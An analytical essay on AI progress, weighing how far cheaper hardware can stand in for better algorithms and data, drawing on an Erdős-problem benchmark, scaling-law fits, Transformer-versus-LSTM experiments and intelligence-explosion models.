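Most work outside mathematics has no program like Lean that can mark an answer right or wrong. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus made this point about cancer research and military strategy. Repeated attempts therefore help least in such fields, which are also where people would most like to use them.

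The formula above applies to a single problem, but in a collection, some problems are far harder than others. Suppose that the chance of success per attempt ranges from nearly 1 down to one in a million, with equally many problems in each tenfold band. Ten attempts solve most of the problems in the easiest band, a hundred solve most of those in the next band as well, and so on. Each tenfold increase in computation solves about another sixth of the collection, so the share solved grows with the logarithm of computation. This assumes an even spread, but any collection with a wide range of difficulty will behave roughly the same way.

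### The Erdős test

Few AI companies disclose how much computation their best results took. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that companies also announce their successes but not their failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". For instance, OpenAI presented solutions to ten open problems in the summer of 2026, but thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, says only that the company had tried its model on "a bunch" of open problems like these.

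The best public data come from a test that Epoch AI released in September 2026. It consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones he thought important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation, 72 hours of working time and no internet access.

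Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models on 68 problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. The other four models solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same version of Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

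| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and solved two problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much, and solved five. Most of that money went to failed attempts. The cheapest solutions to the five problems cost less than $1,600 in total, but nobody knew in advance which problems Astra could solve.

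The larger budget and the repeated attempts both seem to have helped. All the solutions to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so Astra would not have completed any of them within the original budget. For two of the three, only one attempt in three succeeded.

Epoch AI stresses that this is not a controlled comparison. The budget per attempt, the number of attempts and the software that let Astra use its tools all varied, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. A controlled experiment, which Epoch AI suggests as future work, would keep the software fixed, raise only the budget or only the number of attempts, and treat every problem alike. Until someone runs one, there are only two totals, which are too few to show how performance changes as computation increases.

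Dollar costs are also an imperfect measure of computation, because they depend on what the seller charges and because some of the money paid for translating arguments into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems earlier in 2026, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Astra may have found correct arguments that were too expensive to formalise.

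Astra made 172 attempts on the other 63 problems without solving any. If its average chance of success on them had been above about 1.7% per attempt, the probability of 172 straight failures would have been less than 5%. The average could still be practically zero, in which case cheaper hardware would not help, or it could be 1%. If it is 1% for every problem, a hundred attempts at each would solve about 40 of the 63. At $1,150 per attempt, roughly the average so far, that would cost about $7 million today and $450,000 once computation is sixteen times as cheap.

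Some of the problems were solvable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at Erdős's problems. One to two per cent of the attempts had succeeded, mostly on easier problems. That rate is not directly comparable with Astra's 3%, because Bloom chose the 68 problems for their difficulty and the models were different.

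### What exponential hardware growth then yields

Suppose that a system's score S rises by b points each time its computation C doubles:

S = a + b log₂ C

If hardware doubles the available computation every T years, then log₂ C grows by 1/T each year, and the score grows by b/T points each year. This growth is linear because the logarithm cancels out the hardware's exponential growth. An engine that gains 36 points per doubling, on hardware that doubles in speed every two years, gains 18 points a year. After ten years it would score 74% against the same engine on the original hardware. With a 52-fold speedup, enough to do a year's work in a week, it would score about 77%. An engine that gains 96 points per doubling, like Stockfish 13, would score 96% with the same speedup.

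We can apply the same calculation to the Erdős test, though with much less confidence. Astra solved three more problems for about ten times the money. If computation per dollar rises by 30 to 50% a year, it takes six to nine years to grow tenfold. An owner with a fixed budget could then expect one more solution every two or three years.

Yudkowsky describes logarithmic returns as one of several positions in the debate about self-improving AI. If an AI that invests w units of work in improving itself gets back only log(w), reinvesting the gain adds less and less, and the process soon stalls. He doubts that returns are this poor, because our ancestors' brains grew only about fourfold in five million years while their abilities grew enormously. This is a fair objection for an AI that can redesign itself, but not for an unchanged one, because brains were also reorganised as they grew, and he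 thinks most of the improvement came from better "software".

In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, Sandberg similarly observes that hardware had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 (30 doublings) without an equally radical improvement in the intelligence of AI as a whole. Programs also improved over those forty years, so hardware alone presumably achieved even less.

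Some returns grow in proportion to computation rather than logarithmically. For a single hard problem with a reliable checker, the chance of success at first rises in proportion to the number of attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a thousand attempts give a chance of about 0.1%, and two thousand give about 0.2%. If hardware grows exponentially, so does the chance of success, until it is nearly certain. The number of separate tasks an AI can complete also grows in proportion to computation, provided it can already do each one. An unchanged AI could translate twice as many documents with every doubling of its hardware, while the difficulty of the problems it can solve rises only slowly.

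The shape of progress may also depend on the scale used to measure it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence I rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. Measured as 1/(1 − I), the same progress goes to infinity. He thinks the original scale is more plausible, but adds that a tiny advantage might decide the outcome among very able competitors, as a split second does in a race.

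## Whether hardware progress can replace algorithmic progress

In Bostrom's scenario, the programmers stop work, so the AI can gain only from running faster. If its owner could also use the better chips to train new, larger models with the old training method, hardware would be more likely to make up for the missing programmers. How much the hardware would have to improve depends on how much a better training method would have helped.

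### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare algorithmic progress with hardware progress by measuring a new method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which computation would have to grow for the old method to match the new one. If the old method needs 3 × 10^20 operations to train a model to a certain standard and the new one needs 10^20, the gain is 3. If computation per dollar improves by 49% a year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, someone who keeps the old method and a fixed budget can match what the new method achieves today after ln 3 / ln 1.49 = 2.8 years.

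Gains from better hardware and better algorithms multiply. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the effective computation available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. The computation itself grew by a factor of 300,000, and better algorithms supplied the remaining factor of 25.

However, the gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the problem. A simple program sorts a list of n items by comparing every item with every other, which takes about n² steps. Quicksort takes about n log₂ n steps on average. For a thousand items, that is about a hundredth as many steps, and hardware improving at 49% a year would match the gain in under twelve years. For a billion items, Quicksort takes about 33 million times fewer steps, and hardware would need 43 years to match it.

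### What a lower loss costs

Developers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss. For each token this is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and they average it over a large amount of text. As developers increase the size of the model and the amount of training text together, the loss falls along a curve of the form

L = E + A·C^(−α)

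C is the training computation. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. A and α are constants that depend on the method and the text. If the method stays the same, reducing L − E to a fraction r of its former value takes r^(−1/α) times as much computation.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured α for two kinds of language model, LSTMs and Transformers. An LSTM, the leading design before 2017, processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can use every earlier token directly. The table also includes a larger α that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found for Transformers in 2022.

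| Method | α | Computation to cut L − E by 10% | Computation to halve it | Cut after ten years of hardware progress at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.067 | 4.8× | 31,000× | 23% |
| Transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.093 | 3.1× | 1,700× | 31% |
| Transformer (Hoffmann and co-authors) | 0.154 | 2.0× | 90× | 46% |

The two Transformer figures come from different texts, divided into tokens in different ways, so the gap between them does not measure progress. The LSTM and the first Transformer used the same text and tokens.

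Hardware alone therefore lowers the loss predictably but slowly. Each equal reduction in loss also takes more computation than the one before. With an α of 0.093, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes 1.7 times as much computation if the loss starts 2.0 above its floor, and 11 times as much if it starts 0.5 above. These figures don't measure how useful the model becomes, since a small fall in loss can bring a large change in what it can do.

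### Measurements from 2013 to 2024

In 2013 Katja Grace compared algorithmic and hardware progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and some mathematical problems. For chess and Go, she estimated how much a doubling of hardware adds to a program's rating and credited the rest of the improvement to software. According to Hernandez and Brown, she found that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware in many of the fields. She considered these figures optimistic, partly because people are more likely to notice and measure fields that are improving quickly.

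Algorithms did much better in one of those fields, mixed-integer programming, which covers problems such as scheduling where some of the answers must be whole numbers. On a set of 1,892 practical problems, with the hardware held fixed, commercial programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. The total speedup was several hundred thousand times, compared with about 1,500 times from Moore's law. The test's designer ran a company that sold one of the programs, but he stopped each search after about eight hours, which made the older programs look better than they were.

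Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation it took to train an image recognition program to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the current wave of interest in such systems. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, while Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. The new program needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. The gain falls to a factor of 30 if one counts only the first 62 of AlexNet's 90 passes, after which it had almost reached its final accuracy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a faster rate for image classification, with the necessary computation halving every nine months.

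For language models, Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling about every eight months. Hardware improving at 49% a year would take 25 years to match that gain. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published systems, which gave a total but not the contribution of each invention. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify those contributions by experiment.

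### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues first took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components saved little computation. A better way of marking each word's position reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer formula between the matrix multiplications by 1.17, and a change in how the network rescales its numbers by 1.87. Different schedules for the size of the training steps made a difference of less than 5%.

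The gains also didn't multiply. Restoring four older components together should have lowered efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was only 1.33. Presumably an old component works worse in a new design than in its original one, so testing components separately exaggerates their value. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a gain of 7.9 times at this size. Even including published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100 times, far short of 22,000.

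They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. Because the Transformer's α is larger, its advantage grows with the computation. The two have equal loss when

39.7 · C_L^(−0.067) = 86.2 · C_T^(−0.093)

where C_L is the LSTM's computation and C_T the Transformer's. A Transformer trained with 10^15 operations matches an LSTM trained with about six times as many. If the curves continue, a Transformer trained with 10^18 matches an LSTM with about 90 times as many. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The newer components behave differently. An early-style Transformer has an α of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so their value changes much less with size.

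The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided computation between model size and training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in computation into the model, so that a developer with ten times the computation would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and co-authors found in 2022 that both should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction gives a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and the same formula gives a gain of about 7-fold at 10^23.

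The reconstructed total gain over the LSTM is 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a size taken as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between parameters and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else | 2.6 |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the steady "algorithmic progress" in earlier estimates came from growing budgets, which made a few inventions increasingly valuable.

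The experiments were small, though. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs from 2017. The LSTM runs ended below 10^17 operations, so the total depends on extrapolating the curves across five orders of magnitude. With the loss at 10^16 operations held fixed, the total falls to 485 if the gap between the two values of α is 25% smaller than measured, and rises to 35,860 if the gap is 25% larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The finding that the two inventions account for most of the gain is more reliable than the total, because it held in every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

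They may have understated the role of scale by treating the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which that gain also grows with computation. It is a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations in one study and 20 at 10^20 in the other.

If these results hold for large models, hardware and algorithms are partly complements. The Transformer gave a much smaller gain on the computers of 2017 than on those of 2023. For a developer limited to 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all algorithmic progress may amount to a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law gives in a decade.

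Hardware would still have been a poor replacement for the Transformer. A developer who had kept using LSTMs would have needed 3,360 times as much computation, or about 4 × 10^25 operations, to match a typical notable model of 2023. The computation used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, mostly through higher spending, so at that rate the delay would have been about six years. With a flat budget and hardware improving at 49% a year, the delay would have been 20 years.

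The delay would probably have been longer, because these figures count only operations. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, even in training, while a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. The Transformer is therefore better suited to chips that get faster mainly by adding parallel circuits. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) lists this as a separate link between hardware and algorithmic progress, since new software can make it possible to use more hardware efficiently.

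### Better data

"Algorithmic progress" usually includes better training text, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested both text and training recipes. For each year between 2019 and 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public collection of text. They then trained small models on the combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. With 10^19 operations, six years of better text gave a gain of 12, while better recipes over the same period gave 3.7.

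Combining the newest text with the newest recipe gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. This is much less than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains (12 × 3.7) would give. Hardware improving at 30 to 49% a year would have given a gain of 5 to 11 times over the same period. At this size, hardware progress therefore nearly matched the combined gain from public research on text and training.

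Patel and Han think research on models mattered mainly because it made large amounts of computation usable at all, by preventing failures that occur only in long training runs on many chips. They also expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

Hardware's contribution looks smaller when measured in dollars. In 2019 OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 on computation to train GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat now trains a model to the same score for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that this drop might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program to the chips, and 8 from better text. He has never trained a language model and offers the split as a rough guess. If it is right, training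 the model with the methods and text of 2019 would cost about $7,200 today. Hardware improving at 49% a year would take another eleven and a half years to bring that down to $73.

### How fast methods improve now

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how much the training computation needed for a given level of performance falls each year. The table converts several of these estimates, and the two experimental results above, into years of hardware progress.

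| Estimate | Gain per year | Hardware needs, at 49% a year | Hardware needs, at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |
| Anson Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 3× | 2.8 years | 4.2 years |
| Anson Ho and co-authors, 2025 | 6× | 4.5 years | 6.8 years |
| Aaron Scher, 2025, median | 16× | 7.0 years | 10.6 years |

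Even on the lowest estimate, hardware progress takes more than a year to match one year of progress in methods. Someone with a fixed budget who kept using an old method would therefore fall further behind every year, by one month according to the first row of the table and by six years according to the last.

The uncertainty within each estimate is as large as the differences between estimates. The 95% interval for the threefold estimate runs from 1.5 to 64, and Scher's own best guess, 20 times a year, has an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, and most tests become too easy within a few years, so few models can be compared over a long period.

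To measure algorithmic progress, some researchers pick a level of performance and look for models that reached it with less and less computation. Few models qualify, so a single pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation, which would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year. Others fit an equation to all the models and have to assume how performance depends on computation and time. Anson Ho assumed in a 2024 statistical model that all companies have equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false, and that the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower.

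The estimates also differ in what they count. Most largely miss training done after a model has learned to predict text, such as training it to reason at length. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. If a study counts only the small model's computation, distillation looks extremely efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation.

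Hardware gains can also be counted as algorithmic gains. Byrnes describes a company that adds chips, loses efficiency because the chips wait for each other, and then recovers it with better software. Its engineers may record an algorithmic gain, but from the outside the company just has more chips working as efficiently as before. He suspects that such double counting is behind the 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress is about fourfold a year.

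Epoch AI's overall guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The evidence supports "several times a year" much better than any particular number. It doesn't show that new ideas alone produce that gain, because the estimates also include better training text and old ideas that pay off more at larger scale. For example, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of growing mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all relative to ordinary Transformers of the same size, over which its advantage stays at a factor of 2.

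### Falling prices for running a model

Better methods also make finished models cheaper to run, by letting a smaller model match a larger one. *The Price of Progress* separates this effect from cheaper hardware, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for models that were the cheapest at their level of performance. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should already keep its price close to cost. Prices fell more among all models than among open ones, and the difference is therefore a rough measure of shrinking profit margins.

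| Yearly fall in price at equal performance | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |

On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for about a fifth of the fall on the science questions and a seventh on the mathematics. Someone who keeps the same model benefits from that part, and perhaps from the part due to competition if they rent their computing. They don't get the threefold gain from algorithms, which requires replacing the model.

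The threefold figure is uncertain despite the agreement between the two tests. Its 90% interval is 1.5 to 6.8 for the science questions and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. It also depends on leaving out models that cost more than an earlier, better one. With all open models included, the estimate for the science questions drops to 0.85, which would mean no algorithmic progress. One reason to leave these models out is that buyers who care about price would avoid them, but companies also design models for purposes that these tests don't measure.

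Byrnes thinks that distillation explains most of the threefold gain. If so, cheap small models improve because they are trained on the outputs of new, expensive large ones, so the price of matching an older model's performance depends partly on how much computation goes into the newest models.

### Where more computation does not help

For some problems, the number of steps the old method needs grows so fast with problem size that better hardware hardly matters. For example, a program might find the best combination of n yes-or-no choices by testing all 2^n of them. If hardware improves by 49% a year, it will be 54 times faster in ten years, but a machine that can handle 60 choices today will then handle only about 66. A method whose number of steps grows as 1.3^n could handle 158 choices today in the same number of steps. It would also gain more from the faster hardware, 15 choices instead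 of 6.

A shortage of training data limits hardware in a different way. Hoffmann and co-authors fitted the loss as

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of text. Take a model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Its loss is 0.25 above the floor, of which the limited text accounts for 0.18. If no more text is available, even an infinitely large model can't remove that 0.18. But a developer with enough text could reach the same loss with only 6.5 times the original computation, by training a model of 76 billion parameters on 8.5 trillion tokens.

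The formula assumes that each token is new. Developers can train on the same text several times, but Patel and Han report that repeating a collection many times works worse than using a larger one of lower average quality. Most of the collections they tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, so better selection is also limited by a finite supply of text. Developers can use computation to produce more data by having models write training text, but Patel and Han didn't test how well this works. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages will slow AI progress without stopping it.

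Some methods can never reach the required performance. A program that predicts each word from the two words before it cannot use anything earlier in the text, however much text it is trained on. Gundlach and colleagues note that if an old method's performance levels off below a new method's, the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

More copies of a model have a similar limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to economic models in which enough beginners can always replace one outstanding researcher. In his own model, AI research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, and an AI can do only a share a of them. However much computation the AI gets, research output cannot rise above

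(1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers produce alone, where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, an AI that can do half of the tasks raises output at most 5.9 times, even on unlimited hardware. One that can do 90% of them could raise it up to about 370 times. If the AI is unchanged, its share of the tasks presumably stays about the same, and better hardware only brings output closer to that ceiling.

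### Sutton's argument for relying on computation

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case for hardware in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computation eventually outperformed methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a problem. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs built around human understanding of the game, and he saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wrote that built-in knowledge helps at first but, after some years of computation getting cheaper, limits the program's progress. He named search and learning as the methods that continue to benefit from more computation.

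Sutton's argument is about which methods researchers should look for. It doesn't imply that they can stop looking, since search and learning programs are algorithms too. The Transformer fits his description very well, because it is a general method whose advantage grows with computation. But someone who had relied on hardware alone from 2016 on would still be training LSTMs, which are also general learning programs but use the same chips much less efficiently.

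The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and chose and labelled the training images. Brooks also doubted that Moore's law would continue to provide the same gains. His first point has held up better than his second. Patel and Han found that careful choice of text was worth more than six years of improved recipes, but computation per dollar has kept growing quickly.

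Even there, Sutton may turn out to be right at larger scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study Forethought cites, found that removing poor text helps when computation is scarce, but that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped create AlexNet, thinks new ideas have become more important again. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. His current company has far less money for computing than its largest rivals, so he has an interest in being right. His view is also compatible with the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, in which a rare new design mattered more than many small refinements.

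### Whether methods can improve without more hardware

As Brundage notes, faster machines also help produce better algorithms, because researchers can run more experiments. The algorithmic gains in the estimates above are therefore partly due to hardware progress.

Running larger experiments may matter as much as running more of them. When a method's advantage grows with scale, a small test can make it look worthless. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, so researchers would be unlikely to overlook it. Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. Epoch AI cites a researcher on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 who found that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

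Forethought compares efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in computation, using somewhat higher estimates than those in the revised paper by Gundlach and colleagues. With computation growing as it actually did, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If computation had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that progress would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

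However, Epoch AI observes that models improved over the past year even though training computation grew little, and it thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Many improvements in data take little computation to test, because a researcher can train small models on different selections of text and compare them. Patel and Han think AI systems doing research could greatly speed up this work.

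Tadepalli asks whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research with a fixed amount of hardware. They would need to become more efficient, so that the same chips can support more research, and take over a growing share of research tasks. He compares recent growth in efficiency, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, with growth in research staff, 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, so each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Any factor above 2 is enough to sustain the acceleration, provided AI's share of tasks also grows fast enough.

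A ratio this close to 1 is weak evidence either way. When Tadepalli varies his inputs over the published range, research keeps accelerating in 49% of cases, though he warns against reading this as a probability. His model also leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments. Published estimates of how well researchers can make up for missing computation range from hardly at all to quite easily, so adding computation to the model could change the result.

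If larger machines make new kinds of algorithm worth using, researchers who have to stop adding hardware at 10^32 operations per training run may find improvements that are out of reach at 10^27. Forethought therefore thinks gains that grow with scale could make a later burst of software progress either less or more likely, depending on how much hardware has accumulated before it begins.
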